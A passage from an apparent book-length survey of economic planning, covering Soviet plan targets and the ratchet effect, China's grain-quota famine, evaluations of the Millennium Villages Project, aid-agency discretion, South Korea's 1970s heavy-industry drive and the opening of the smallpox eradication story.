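Some of the rule-breaking helped the plan. Managers collected illicit payments from their customers and used the cash to buy furniture, building materials and car parts from ordinary shops, in competition with households. Kim found from family budget surveys that enterprises accounted for about 21 per cent of retail sales of consumer goods between 1969 and 1990. Harrison and Kim call managers who broke the rules in this way for the factory's sake corrupt but loyal. The extra supplies let the factory produce more and reduced its need to deceive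 the planners, which gave the planners some reason to tolerate the practice.

### The ratchet effect

Planners who suspect a factory is hiding capacity can wait for a good year and then raise its target. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed the problem for the factory, which must then weigh a higher reward now against more ambitious targets later.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the later cost can be. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 1 for each unit produced above the target. Next year's target rises by a share *s* of this year's excess, and the manager values a bonus paid next year at *d* times the same bonus paid today. The manager then produces one extra unit this year and keeps output in later years the same.

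Next year's target is higher by *s*, so next year's bonus is lower by *s*, a loss worth *sd* today. Because next year's excess is smaller, the target rises by less after that, and in the second year it is higher by only *s*(1 − *s*). That loss is worth *s*(1 − *s*)*d*² today. Each later loss is *d*(1 − *s*) times the one before it, so the total is

*sd* / (1 − *d*(1 − *s*)).

With *s* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.9, the losses are 0.45 in the first year, about 0.20 in the second, about 0.09 in the third, and so on, for a total of 0.82. The manager therefore keeps only 18 per cent of the reward and will produce the extra unit only if that share outweighs the effort.

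The problem persists even if planners raise the target by only a tenth of the excess. The manager still loses 47 per cent of the bonus, because the higher target lasts longer. The loss depends heavily on the manager's outlook, though. A manager who expects to change jobs soon, and so has a *d* of 0.5, keeps two-thirds of the bonus even when *s* is 0.5. The calculation assumes that planners follow the same rule every year, which real planners did not, so it describes the incentive but cannot be used to estimate how much output the Soviet Union lost.

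Studies of American and British workplaces found that workers on piece rates also held back output, so the problem is not specific to socialism. One remedy is to promise not to penalize people for a good year, but a government desperate for more output will struggle to keep that promise, and managers will find it hard to believe.

### False reports

A manager who had missed the target could also report goods that did not exist, which Soviet officials called *pripiski* ("add-ons"). These lies were usually easy to check, so managers needed accomplices.

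In July 1946 the government issued a secret decree calling for a determined struggle against the practice. Harrison found records of 129 trials between October 1946 and January 1947, in which courts convicted 242 of the 249 defendants and sentenced four to death. Moscow required the justice ministry of every Soviet republic to send monthly reports on the trials, but eight ministries sent none.

The severity did not last. Harrison concludes that low-level false accounting was pervasive, and that the authorities usually reprimanded the offenders they discovered instead of taking them to court. Enforcement was difficult partly because managers had to break some rules to fulfil the plan at all, so their superiors could not easily tell loyal rule-breakers from thieves. Local party officials were supposed to catch offenders, but their own promotions depended on the same plan. People who reported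 their bosses often suffered for it, because the bosses were nearby and the authorities who had encouraged them to speak were far away.

Former Soviet officials told researchers that most of the lies were small, because large ones were dangerous. Nove argued that if managers exaggerate to about the same extent every year, the statistics overstate output but give roughly the right growth rate. The researcher Stephen Shenfield replied that managers probably lied more when the plan was more ambitious. If so, the statistics were least reliable when plans were most ambitious.

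### What Soviet industry achieved

Even so, Soviet industry grew quickly for decades. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to remove hidden price rises from the official figures, and Harrison and Kim regard its estimates as the best attempt at an extremely difficult task. For 1951 to 1987 they compare as follows:

| Branch of industry | Official growth, % a year | CIA estimate, % a year |
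|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Chemicals | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| Construction materials | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Electric power | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Iron and steel | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Fuels | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Light industry | 5.4 | 4.3 |

The gap between the official and CIA growth rates is widest in machinery, where a factory could always bring out a new model, and almost disappears in fuels, where passing off the same product as a better one was much harder. Over 36 years, machinery output would grow to about 46 times its starting level at the official rate and about 7 times at the CIA's. Even a sevenfold increase is large, and electric power grew about sixteenfold.

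Harrison and Kim credit the system with full employment and, after a very bad start in the 1930s and 1940s, rising living standards. In their model, a more ambitious plan makes managers both produce more and deceive more, so pressure from above raises real output up to a point. If planners demand more than any mixture of work and deception can achieve, people stop trying and output collapses.

These growth rates do not show whether the Soviet Union would have grown more slowly without central planning. They also count goods that few people wanted, and the early industrial drive coincided with a famine that killed millions of people in 1932 and 1933. But the power stations are evidence that targets can work, despite the stories about thick steel.

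Soviet growth slowed markedly in the 1970s. In *The Responsive Economy*, von Geldern argues that by the mid-1960s the country had a complex modern economy and could no longer grow by forcing higher targets on giant plants such as the Magnitogorsk steelworks. The most desirable growth was in consumer goods, for which producers had to follow changing tastes. Harrison and Kim put more weight on a decision in the mid-1970s to set easier targets, after which managers spent more of their illicit cash on consumption and less on production. Plan pressure is hard to measure, so Harrison and Kim infer it largely from what officials said they intended. Both explanations may be right, and von Geldern's also fits Hayek's argument, because planners can set a sensible target for electricity much more easily than for shoes.

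### Grain quotas in China

China's Communist government adopted central planning in the 1950s, when about four-fifths of the population worked in farming. By the end of the decade it had merged the farms into collectives, banned private trade and private stores of grain, and largely stopped villagers from moving away. Every autumn officials collected grain to feed the cities, pay for imported industrial equipment and build up reserves. The rest had to feed the villagers, who ate in communal kitchens, until the next harvest.

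In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly, and local officials moved many farm workers into industrial projects. Grain output per head fell by about 15 per cent in 1959. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, nearly all of them in the countryside.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, start from the surprising finding that rural China as a whole seems to have had enough food. In the 19 provinces they studied, which held 77 per cent of the country's population, the grain left in the countryside after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest provided about 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that an average person needed 804 calories a day to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child growth.

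The estimate of 804 calories looks too low to rely on, and villagers had to save some of the grain for seed. But the average was above even the higher figure. The official statistics would also have to be very wrong to reverse the result. For the average to fall below 804 calories, the state would have had to take 73 per cent of the harvest, rather than the recorded 24 per cent. So millions probably starved because some villages had far less than the average.

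To find out which ones, Meng and colleagues needed harvest figures that officials had not inflated. They used data from before and after the Great Leap to estimate how grain output depended on temperature, rainfall, suitability for growing grain, land area and rural population. These factors explained 93 per cent of the variation in output. They then used the same factors to estimate each province's harvest in the famine years, and compared it with the number of deaths, allowing for total and urban population.

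In ordinary years, they found no clear relationship between grain output per head and death rates, but during the famine, provinces that produced more grain had higher death rates. An increase of one standard deviation in productivity went with an increase of about half a standard deviation in mortality.

Officials might have misreported deaths as well as harvests, so Meng and colleagues also counted survivors by year of birth in 511 counties, using the 1990 census, which officials in 1959 could not have falsified. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had unusually few survivors born in the famine years, even compared with other counties in the same province. These counts do not show how many old people died.

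### Why better farmland meant more deaths

Meng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the state set its quotas. Officials estimated how much a place would produce, subtracted what villagers needed for food and seed, and claimed the rest. Productive places therefore had to give up a larger share of their harvest. Officials set the quota in advance and could not easily change it. They often needed more than a year to establish what a place had produced, so they usually based the estimate on harvests from two or more years earlier.

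An example with invented figures, all in kilograms per head, shows the effect. Two regions have the same population, and everyone needs 200 kg of grain a year.

| | Richer region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Quota (expected harvest minus 200) | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest, one-fifth lower | 320 | 200 |
| Left after the quota | 120 | 150 |

The richer region still has the better harvest, but its people have less to eat. When harvests fall by one-fifth, the richer region loses 80 kg a head and the poorer region loses only 50 kg. Because the quotas stay the same, the villagers bear the whole loss.

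If officials had recalculated the quotas after the harvest, they would have taken 120 kg per person from the richer region and nothing from the poorer one, leaving everyone in both with 200 kg. The state would have collected less than half of what it expected, so it would have had to cut supplies to the cities, exports or reserves. Fixing the quotas as shares of the harvest (50 per cent and 20 per cent) would have divided the loss between the villagers and the state, and left everyone in both regions with 160 kg.

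The government set quotas without regard to the current harvest because local leaders had often underreported their grain. They did so partly to keep some for themselves or their neighbours and partly to hold down the government's expectations of future harvests, which is the ratchet effect again. If the quota depends on this year's report, everyone has a reason to report a bad harvest. A fixed quota removes that incentive, but it also denies relief to villagers who really have had a bad harvest.

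Meng and colleagues tested the explanation with data from 1954 to 1964. They estimated what officials would have expected each province to produce and measured how far the actual harvest fell short. Death rates were roughly level where the harvest met or exceeded expectations, and broadly rose with the size of the shortfall elsewhere. By comparing these deaths with the number they would predict without shortfalls, they attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths to the quota system. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The estimate also combines two effects that they could not separate, since officials who did not know how small the harvest was both took too much grain in the autumn and were late in sending any back.

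Officials based the 1959 grain quotas on harvest levels that villages were no longer reaching. Villagers knew this, but local leaders delivered the grain anyway, some because they feared punishment and others because they trusted the new government to send food if stocks ran out.

### Inflated reports and the Lushan meeting

During the Great Leap many local leaders began to exaggerate their harvests because they felt pressure to meet their targets or hoped for promotion. Meng and colleagues think this could have made the famine worse where later checks did not correct the figures, because the government would have expected more grain than there was. In the 19 provinces they studied, the harvest fell from 142 million tons in 1958 to 123 million in 1959, but the state's share rose from 19 to 24 per cent, so it collected more grain in total.

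The government had also weakened its own ability to find out what was happening. A purge in 1957 had sent many capable officials, including statisticians, for re-education. Mao had the Standing Committee, the roughly seven people who made almost all decisions about grain, meet six times a year instead of twice a week.

The clearest warning came from Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, at a party meeting at Lushan in July 1959, about four months before the autumn collection. He is the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine. Many of the others did not believe that harvests had fallen or that more people were dying. They argued that if it was true, the cause must be lax enforcement of the collective system, which made failure a reason to apply the policy more strictly. Mao then dismissed Peng and began a campaign against "right opportunists", which made it still more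 dangerous for lower officials to report a shortage.

Feedback was blocked in both ways, because the usual procedures were too slow to measure the harvest in time and the leaders rejected the warning that did reach them. The government did not begin to respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after the deadliest months. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside and importing more grain than it exported.

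### Other explanations for the famine

The Chinese government blamed the famine on bad weather and dishonest local officials. The economists Li and Yang found that bad weather contributed to the fall in output, as did moving workers off farms and taking too much grain. But a poor harvest cannot by itself explain why people starved when the countryside had enough food on average, or why areas with better farmland suffered more.

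Lin and Yang stressed that the state put city dwellers first, which helps to explain why officials collected so much grain. When Meng and colleagues controlled for the size of each province's urban population, its relationship with deaths had the sign that Lin and Yang would predict but was not statistically significant. The link between farm productivity and deaths remained. The economist Johnson blamed an excessive commitment to exports, but exports were only about 2 per cent of grain production in the late 1950s.

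Political zeal is a more serious rival explanation. Kung and Chen found that radical provincial leaders, often hoping to advance their careers, took more grain, and they attributed about 16 per cent of famine deaths to this. Other researchers blamed the communal kitchens for wasting food. If the most productive provinces were also the most zealous, zeal might fully explain why they suffered more. Meng and colleagues checked this with measures such as the growth of steel production, participation in communal kitchens and the size of the 1957 purge, and found that productive provinces were if anything less zealous. This is good evidence that zeal does not explain why productive places suffered more. However, the measures are crude and complete data existed for only 17 provinces, so the test is weak evidence about how many deaths zeal caused.

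The famine probably required both a quota system that was slow to adjust and leaders who refused to adjust it during the Great Leap. In ordinary years, villagers kept about 0.5 kg less grain for each kilogram by which the harvest fell short of expectations. During the famine, they kept about 0.7 kg less. This suggests that the state normally absorbed a good part of the shortfall but became less willing or able to do so under the Great Leap.

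Meng and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, which killed up to 6.5 million people after the state had taken large amounts of grain. There too, the more productive regions seem to have had higher death rates. They did not test this but offer it as a subject for further research.

After the famine, China kept its quota system largely unchanged but took much less grain. The state's share of the harvest fell from a peak of almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent in 1965, and stayed below 20 per cent for the next twenty years. Output per head later fell by 5 to 10 per cent several times without causing another famine. The smaller quotas may not be the only reason, since the government had also abandoned the worst policies of the Great Leap and no later fall in output was as large as the one in 1959. But they left villagers with more grain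 to absorb the planners' mistakes, which helped even when officials still could not measure the harvest in time.

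## The Millennium Villages and the evidence from aid projects

Villagers in Mao's China had to deliver their grain even when the planners had miscalculated, whereas foreign aid agencies can rarely force anyone to take part. Researchers have also been able to compare some aid projects with places that got no help from them. The verdict on a plan can depend heavily on that comparison, as it did for the Millennium Villages Project, which ran in ten African countries from 2005 to 2015. The economist Jeffrey Sachs led the project, and Easterly, who prefers searchers to planners, was among its critics.

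### The poverty trap and the package

In 2000 the members of the United Nations committed themselves to what became the Millennium Development Goals, targets for reducing poverty, hunger, disease and illiteracy by 2015. A UN team under Sachs estimated that meeting them would require investing $101 to $127 per person per year for ten years. Columbia University's Earth Institute, which Sachs directed, launched the Millennium Villages to show that a package of investments on this scale could work. Staff handed out fertiliser, seed and mosquito nets, built clinics, schools and roads, and hired health workers. The mix varied somewhat between sites.

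By the end of 2006 the project had 14 sites, ten of which grew to at least 25,000 people each. Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Millennium Villages Project*, added up the spending in the core area of those ten sites, where roughly 6,000 people lived. It averaged $132 per person per year in the first half of the project and $109 in the second. The project's own share fell from $66 to $25 as donations declined, and governments, other donors and the communities paid the rest. These figures exclude off-site staff and overheads.

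The package rested on two ideas, which *Aiming High and Falling Low* (Masset, García Hombrados and Acharya, 2019) describes in some detail. One is the poverty trap. Suppose a household with fewer than ten goats has to sell or eat them faster than they breed, until it is down to three, while a household with more than ten can let its herd grow. A household with three goats that receives two more from a donor will soon be back to three, but one that receives eight will pass the threshold and keep getting richer without further help. Sachs and his colleagues thought that bad roads, poor health, an inability to save and rapid population growth kept much of Africa below such a threshold, so that only a "big push" would have a lasting effect.

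The other idea is that the parts of the package would reinforce each other. Fertiliser increases the harvest, a healthy farmer loses fewer working days, and a better road lets the farmer sell at a better price. Masset and colleagues turned this into a test of cost. If an integrated project produces an amount *y* of each of *n* results, and a separate project could produce each result at a cost of *c* per unit, then

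cost of the integrated project < *c*₁*y*₁ + *c*₂*y*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*y*ₙ.

Donors had spent billions of dollars on a similar approach, "integrated rural development", in the 1970s and early 1980s, until most specialists concluded that it did not work. Clemens and Demombynes argued in *The New Transparency in Development Economics* (2013) that this history made rigorous evaluation of the Millennium Villages especially important.

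### The missing comparison villages

The project did not choose any comparison villages at the start. *Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project* (Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which Sachs co-wrote, gives two reasons. Earlier studies had shown that the individual measures worked, so the open question was whether a team could deliver all of them on time and within budget, which a control group does not help to answer. The project also lacked the money to work with other villages or to offer them the package later.

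These reasons would have been adequate if the project had claimed only that it could deliver the package. But in June 2010 it published results from five sites after three years and described 18 changes there as "impacts". One was a rise in mobile phone ownership. Clemens and Demombynes found in survey data for Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria that ownership had risen just as fast in places where the project had never worked. Crediting the project with the whole of a change assumes that nothing would have changed without it. When Clemens and Demombynes subtracted the regional and national trends, the average effect across all the indicators was about half of what the project had claimed.

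The project replied that regional trends were a misleading comparison, because governments and charities were doing many of the same things outside the villages. Clemens and Demombynes answered that an evaluation should measure what the project added to what would have happened anyway, including other people's work. That seems right. The project's objection would matter to someone asking whether mosquito nets prevent malaria, but a donor deciding whether to pay for another village needs to know what the money will add.

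The critics admitted that their own estimates were also weak. Clemens and Demombynes (2010), in *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?*, wrote that neither method was a rigorous evaluation, because the project had picked its sites subjectively and collected no baseline data anywhere else. They thought the project could fix this in its next phase at little extra cost. Sachs dismissed the controversy as "armchair criticism", according to an article from the Center for Global Development, the think tank where Clemens worked.

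The dispute peaked in May 2012, when the project's researchers reported in the Lancet that deaths of young children were falling by 7.8 per cent a year at the sites, three times as fast as in rural areas nationally. Clemens, Demombynes and others pointed out that both halves of the comparison were wrong, and that child mortality was falling more slowly at the sites than nationwide. The project withdrew the comparison, and Sachs accepted that the critics were right about how to make it. Gelman and colleagues later conceded that not including a control group from the beginning had been "a shortcoming of the project".

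### Ten sites after ten years

For the final evaluation, Mitchell and colleagues had to choose comparison villages retrospectively. They divided each country into areas the size of the project's core site and looked for areas that resembled it in farming conditions, climate, population density and distance from a city. In seven countries they could also match on health, education and household wealth, using surveys from 2006 or earlier. They generally chose five comparison villages per country, all at least 10 km from the project. In 2015 they surveyed about 300 households in each core site and another 300 in its comparison villages.

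They measured 40 outcomes. Averaged over the ten sites, 30 were significantly better in the project villages and none was significantly worse. Some of the main results were:

| Outcome in 2015 | Project villages | Comparison villages |
|---|---|---|
| People living on less than $1.25 a day | 60% | 60% |
| Farming households using mineral fertiliser | 66% | 33% |
| Births attended by skilled staff | 91% | 69% |
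| Children under five with malaria | 19% | 34% |
| Children under five with stunted growth | 26% | 30% |
| Deaths before the age of five, per 1,000 births | 62 | 85 |

The project had set targets for 31 of the outcomes. It met ten and missed sixteen, and the result for the other five was unclear. It did best in maternal health, where it met four of five targets.

Masset and colleagues accept the count of 30 out of 40 but think it overstates the project's effect. The list includes four measures of mosquito-net use, four of anaemia and four of malaria, so one real improvement can count several times. It also includes farmers' use of fertiliser and improved seed, but the project directly supplied and subsidised these inputs, and using them is not a benefit in itself.

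A bigger problem is that nobody knows how the two groups of villages compared in 2005. Sachs's team had looked for places with supportive local leaders, and such places might have done better than others even without help. Mitchell and colleagues could match villages only on geography in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, the three countries with the largest estimated effects. The researchers acknowledge that either poor matching or real success could explain those estimates.

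### Northern Ghana

The only evaluation with comparison villages from the outset covers a fifteenth site, which the British government funded in northern Ghana from 2012 to 2016. The site had 35 villages and about 27,000 people, more than 80 per cent of whom lived below the national poverty line. Masset and colleagues paired each project village with one comparison village nearby and another further away. Their five annual surveys covered roughly 2,100 households, fewer than 5 per cent of which dropped out. For each outcome, they subtracted the change in the comparison villages from the change in the project villages, a method called difference-in-difference.

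The project improved 7 of the 29 measurable indicators. The share of children sleeping under treated nets rose by 39 percentage points more than in the comparison villages, access to decent toilets by 30 points, and births with skilled help by 27 points. Contraceptive use and primary school attendance each rose by about 8 points. The share of people with incomes below $1.25 a day fell by 9 points, and poverty among people with jobs fell by a similar amount. But poverty measured by household consumption did not fall detectably, and neither did child mortality or the share of underweight children.

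The Ghanaian figures also show why the missing starting data matter so much. Before the project began, under-five mortality was 35 deaths per 1,000 lower in the project villages than in the comparison villages. Part of that gap may have been chance, but researchers who arrived only at the end could easily have credited it to the project. The gap is also larger than the difference of 23 deaths per 1,000 that Mitchell and colleagues found across the ten older sites.

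Barnett, Masset and colleagues (2018) report in *Impact Evaluation of the SADA Millennium Villages Project in Northern Ghana* that people seem to have regarded the extra income as temporary and saved some of it in chickens, guinea fowl and goats. Families also set cash aside for funerals, which they might have put off for years. The evaluators found no evidence that anyone had escaped the poverty trap. They did find less stunting and less severe malaria, and an index that combines health, schooling and living standards improved considerably. However, *Sensitivity matters* (2020), a closer study of that index, traced most of the improvement to a few of its components.

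Masset and colleagues estimated that separate projects could have achieved the same results for $4–5 million. The package cost about $10 million, even after they left out administration and spread the cost of buildings and roads over their useful life. They call the comparison imperfect because the cheaper projects worked in other places and sometimes in ideal conditions. It would have to be wrong by a factor of two for the package to have saved money.

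Some of the spending was poorly matched to the area. Before the project, primary school attendance in the comparison villages was 70 per cent, almost the same as in Ghana as a whole, and malaria was slightly less common than nationally. Only 30 per cent of births there had skilled help, against 74 per cent nationally, and the project achieved one of its largest gains in this area of care. The planners could have seen this in ordinary statistics. *The fog of development*, a comment on the ten-site evaluation, mentions the more familiar complaint that the central package was insensitive to local customs. This complaint is only partly fair to the Ghanaian project, which studied local needs beforehand and dropped some activities that did not work. But Barnett and colleagues found that many of the new toilets were out of use or in disrepair within months. The project had also paid officials and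 health workers extra, often outside the normal local channels, and the district governments had no obvious way to keep paying them.

### Reconciling the two evaluations

Gelman and colleagues argue that the two studies are compatible. The Ghanaian site ran for less than five years, two or three of which would normally be spent on building and hiring, while the other ten sites ran for a decade. Results varied widely among those ten, so one site is a poor guide to the average. They also object that Masset and colleagues treated effects that were not statistically significant as zero.

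The statistical objection is valid for some outcomes. The estimate for malaria in northern Ghana was a fall of about 6 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 14 to a rise of 3. This does not show that the project had no effect on malaria. The objection matters much less for consumption poverty, where the estimate was a rise of 1 point, with a margin of error from a fall of about 6 to a rise of about 8. The project aimed to halve poverty, which would have required a fall of more than 40 points.

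More time does not seem to have solved that problem either, since after ten years consumption poverty at the older sites was the same as in the comparison villages. Gelman and colleagues point out that households in the older villages owned more assets, which is a real gain. They also say that Sachs designed the villages to find out whether integrated development was feasible, not to test the big push. Yet in 2007 the project had promised that people in the poorest parts of rural Africa could "lift themselves out of extreme poverty in five years' time". Judging by both evaluations, the package improved health and farming but did not set off growth that could continue without aid.

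Barnett and colleagues observe that their results came too late to inform a decade of investment in ten countries. This was an unusual case of blocked feedback, because for most of the ten years nobody had collected the data that would have revealed bad news. Unlike the managers at Kongwa, Sachs's subordinates did not have to hide it.

### How often aid projects succeed

Aid projects fail less often than the famous disappointments suggest. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group rates the Bank's projects on a six-point scale after they close, and in most years since 2000 it has rated about 70 per cent or more of them at least moderately satisfactory. That is a much better record than Waterston found for national plans, perhaps because a single project usually has a narrower goal and a manager who controls the budget.

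The ratings measure a project against its own objectives, usually without a comparison group, so a project can score well because its region was improving anyway. They also depend on how ambitious those objectives are. If the Ghanaian project's only objective had been for more women to give birth with skilled help, it would have been a clear success.

Bad government does not explain all the failures. Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay (2013), in *Good Countries or Good Projects?*, studied over 6,000 World Bank projects and found that success varied much more within countries than between them. So the way an agency manages its projects may make a difference.

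### Honig on headquarters and the field

In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), the political scientist Dan Honig used ratings of more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies to study when it helps to let field staff use their own judgement and when headquarters does better to hold them to fixed targets. Honig measured discretion largely from surveys of how donors were carrying out the Paris Declaration, a 2005 agreement on how to give aid. To measure how unpredictable a setting was, Honig used an index of state fragility, which scores countries on factors such as conflict and government effectiveness.

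Projects generally did worse in more fragile countries, but the decline was smaller for agencies that gave their field staff more freedom. This freedom helped most where results were hard to measure, as when an agency tries to improve how a ministry works. When a contractor builds a road in a stable country, headquarters can check the road's length and quality, and tight control works at least as well. Honig also compared eight projects in matched pairs to see how these differences arose in practice.

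The Millennium Villages fit this pattern fairly well, since their largest gains in Ghana were in nets, toilets and attended births, which a distant manager can count. But these counts can miss important failures, such as the abandoned toilets.

Honig's data have some serious limits. The agencies or their evaluators supplied the ratings, and one agency may rate a project "satisfactory" that another would rate "poor". Honig therefore compared projects within each agency. But the data cover only nine agencies, and the ones that trust their field staff may differ in other ways, for example by recruiting better people or choosing easier work in fragile countries. The fragility index also describes a whole country, although working conditions can differ greatly between a capital city and a border district. The study is good evidence that the value of discretion depends on the setting, but weaker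 evidence that an agency would improve by granting more of it.

### Problem-driven iterative adaptation

If field staff are to have more freedom, they need some way of using it. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock proposed one in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation* (2013). They were responding to a common kind of failed reform, in which a government copies the laws and organisation charts of a well-run country, satisfies its donors, and works no better than before. The method, usually shortened to PDIA, goes roughly as follows, taking as an example a health ministry whose clinics keep running out of medicine:

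1. Officials agree on a problem that people in the country care about. "We have no computerised stock system" does not qualify, because it assumes the solution.
2. They ask repeatedly why the problem occurs, and break it into smaller causes. Perhaps clinics order late, or lorries have no fuel.
3. They pick the causes that somebody has the authority, support and ability to tackle now.
4. They try several small remedies, including anything that unusually successful clinics already do.
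5. After a few weeks they look at the results, keep what helped, change or drop the rest, and begin again.

Throughout, senior officials have to protect the people doing the experiments, and a wide group has to take part so that the remedies spread. The method closely resembles Lindblom's small steps. The main difference is that Lindblom described what officials do anyway, while under PDIA they are meant to experiment deliberately and check the results on a schedule.

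The evidence for PDIA consists mostly of case studies, many by its inventors. In *Explaining Positive Deviance in Public Sector Reforms in Development* (2015), Andrews examined 30 successful reforms and found that most of the evidence fitted PDIA, although strong leaders with a ready-made solution also seemed to succeed sometimes. Seabright's objection to collections of failures also applies to this collection of successes, because it cannot show how often officials adapted in the same way and failed.

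PDIA is also awkward to evaluate, because the remedy keeps changing and officials may redefine the problem as they learn. But a ministry could randomly choose which districts get help with the method, then compare how often clinics run out of medicine in districts with and without that help. Such a trial would not show which of the five steps mattered, but it would provide the comparison that the Millennium Villages lacked for most of their history.

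## Two plans that reached their goals: Korean heavy industry and smallpox eradication

Most national plans covered the whole country at once, so nobody can say what would have happened without them. South Korea's drive to build heavy industry in the 1970s is an exception, because the government favoured some industries over others and its statisticians kept detailed records of both. This drive and the worldwide campaign against smallpox are probably the best evidence against the view that ambitious central plans fail.

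### Cheap loans for heavy industry

In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support. North Korea had built up its arms industry during the 1960s, and South Korea had none. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, explains that the South's early attempts to make weapons failed because the materials were not good enough. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee therefore announced a drive to develop six industries: steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Park wanted annual exports of $10 billion by the early 1980s, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Industrial Policy*, and the government wanted heavy industry to supply half of all exports by 1980.

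Foreign lenders had already turned down similar projects. In 1969 the World Bank helped block a steel mill because it thought Korea had no comparative advantage in steel and would do better to make other things and import its steel. Korean planners replied that investment could create an advantage. They chose industries largely by studying Japan, and took parts of their programme from a Japanese plan for 1958 to 1968.

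The government's main tool was credit. About half of all domestic lending was in "policy loans" for purposes it favoured, at interest rates averaging 5 percentage points below those on ordinary loans. Firms in key industries could also choose between a five-year tax holiday, a tax credit for buying machinery and a special depreciation allowance, and on average they were exempt from about 80 per cent of import duties. The government built industrial complexes for them in nine south-eastern regions, as the NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* describes.

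Firms that receive cheap loans can easily become as wasteful as the Soviet factories Kornai described. *From catch-up to frontier* (2024) reports that the Korean government guarded against this by supporting several firms in the same market, so they had to compete. The economist Alice Amsden argued that it also expected results in return, above all exports. Exports were harder to achieve with poor goods than Soviet output targets, which a steelworks could meet by making plate too thick, because foreign buyers could refuse a bad ship. Lane found that import barriers were lower for the targeted industries' products than for those of other industries, so the government did not shelter these firms much at home either. However, Lane measured the effect of the whole package, so the study cannot separate the effect of this discipline from that of the money.

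### Lane's comparison

Lane compared targeted and untargeted industries in two datasets, one covering 278 narrowly defined industries from 1970 to 1986 and a coarser one going back to 1967. Lane measured changes from 1972 using difference-in-differences, the same method the evaluators in northern Ghana used. Output in the two groups had grown at similar rates before 1973, which makes it more plausible that it would have kept doing so without the drive.

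Lane worked with logarithms, in which equal differences stand for equal percentages. The estimated effect on output in the detailed data was 0.838, with a standard error of 0.176. Lane's formula converts this into a percentage:

100 × (exp(0.838 − 0.176²/2) − 1) ≈ 128.

After 1973, the targeted industries produced on average 128 per cent more than they would have if they had grown only as fast as the other industries. The table gives this and other effects, all calculated with the same formula.

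| Effect on targeted industries | Detailed data | Coarser data |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +128% | +77% |
| Investment | +81% | +25% (not significant) |
| Employment | +64% | +31% (not significant) |
| Output per worker | +17% | +17% |
| Prices | −10% | −11% |

Much of the growth came from adding workers and machines. In the 1980s, plants in the targeted industries were only 0 to 6 per cent more productive than other plants after Lane accounted for the labour and capital they used.

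An assassin killed Park in October 1979, and the next government dismantled most of the special support, but the gap in output lasted until at least 1986, when Lane's data end. Export success came more slowly. Lane counted Korea as having a comparative advantage in a product when the product's share of Korean exports exceeded its share of world exports. The drive raised the chance of this by about 11 percentage points, and the gains were largest in the 1980s, after the drive had ended. Heavy industry's share of manufacturing exports passed half by 1983, about three years late. Anyone who judged the drive in 1979 would have missed much of its effect, which may help explain why some earlier economists thought it had hurt exports.

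The planners may have picked industries that were about to grow anyway. Lane points out that foreign lenders did not expect this growth. Lane also compared Korea with countries at a similar level of development and found that, after 1972, Korea was 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to gain an advantage in a heavy industry product. A worldwide boom in heavy industry therefore does not explain the result. The comparison is less able to rule out causes specific to Korea, such as its proximity to Japan and a workforce ready for more advanced work.

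### What the drive cost

A government can make almost any industry grow by giving it enough money, so these results do not show that the drive was worth its cost. Lane says that the study does not account for the costs or for the effect on the whole economy. Its method could not do so, because subtracting the results for one group of industries from those for the other removes any effect common to both, including the effects of inflation and the burden of public debt. Untargeted industries did not shrink, and their investment generally rose, but they might have grown faster with the loans.

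Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, estimated the net benefit of the drive using a model of the economy fitted to data on individual firms. They estimate that South Korea's welfare would have been 3 to 4 per cent lower without the drive, mostly because firms would have had less chance to learn by producing. This is the best available estimate, but it depends on the model being right about how firms learn and how hard it was for them to borrow. Kim, Lee and Shin, in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, also found faster growth, but they found that misallocation within the targeted industries and regions became significantly worse, meaning that more of the labour and capital went to plants that used them badly.

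Korea borrowed heavily abroad during the 1970s, and by the end of the decade some of the new factories had far more capacity than they could use. Oil prices then jumped for a second time, Park died and the rice harvest was disastrous. In 1980 the economy shrank while consumer prices rose by more than a quarter. The drive made the country more vulnerable, but these other shocks make it hard to say how much of the crisis the drive caused.

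A dictatorship ran the drive. Park had seized almost unlimited power in late 1972, which Lane counts among the events that made the drive possible. His government jailed critics and suppressed independent trade unions. In May 1980 the army killed large numbers of people protesting against military rule in the city of Gwangju. No estimate of economic welfare includes these abuses. The Korean case does not show that such a drive needs a dictator, since Japan built up the same industries as a democracy.

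### A goal of zero cases

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. In 1959 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), resolved to eradicate it. Progress was limited until 1966, when the assembly voted $2.4 million for a more intensive programme. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* describes the initial strategy, in which every country would vaccinate 80 per cent of its people and collect weekly reports of cases from all its health units.

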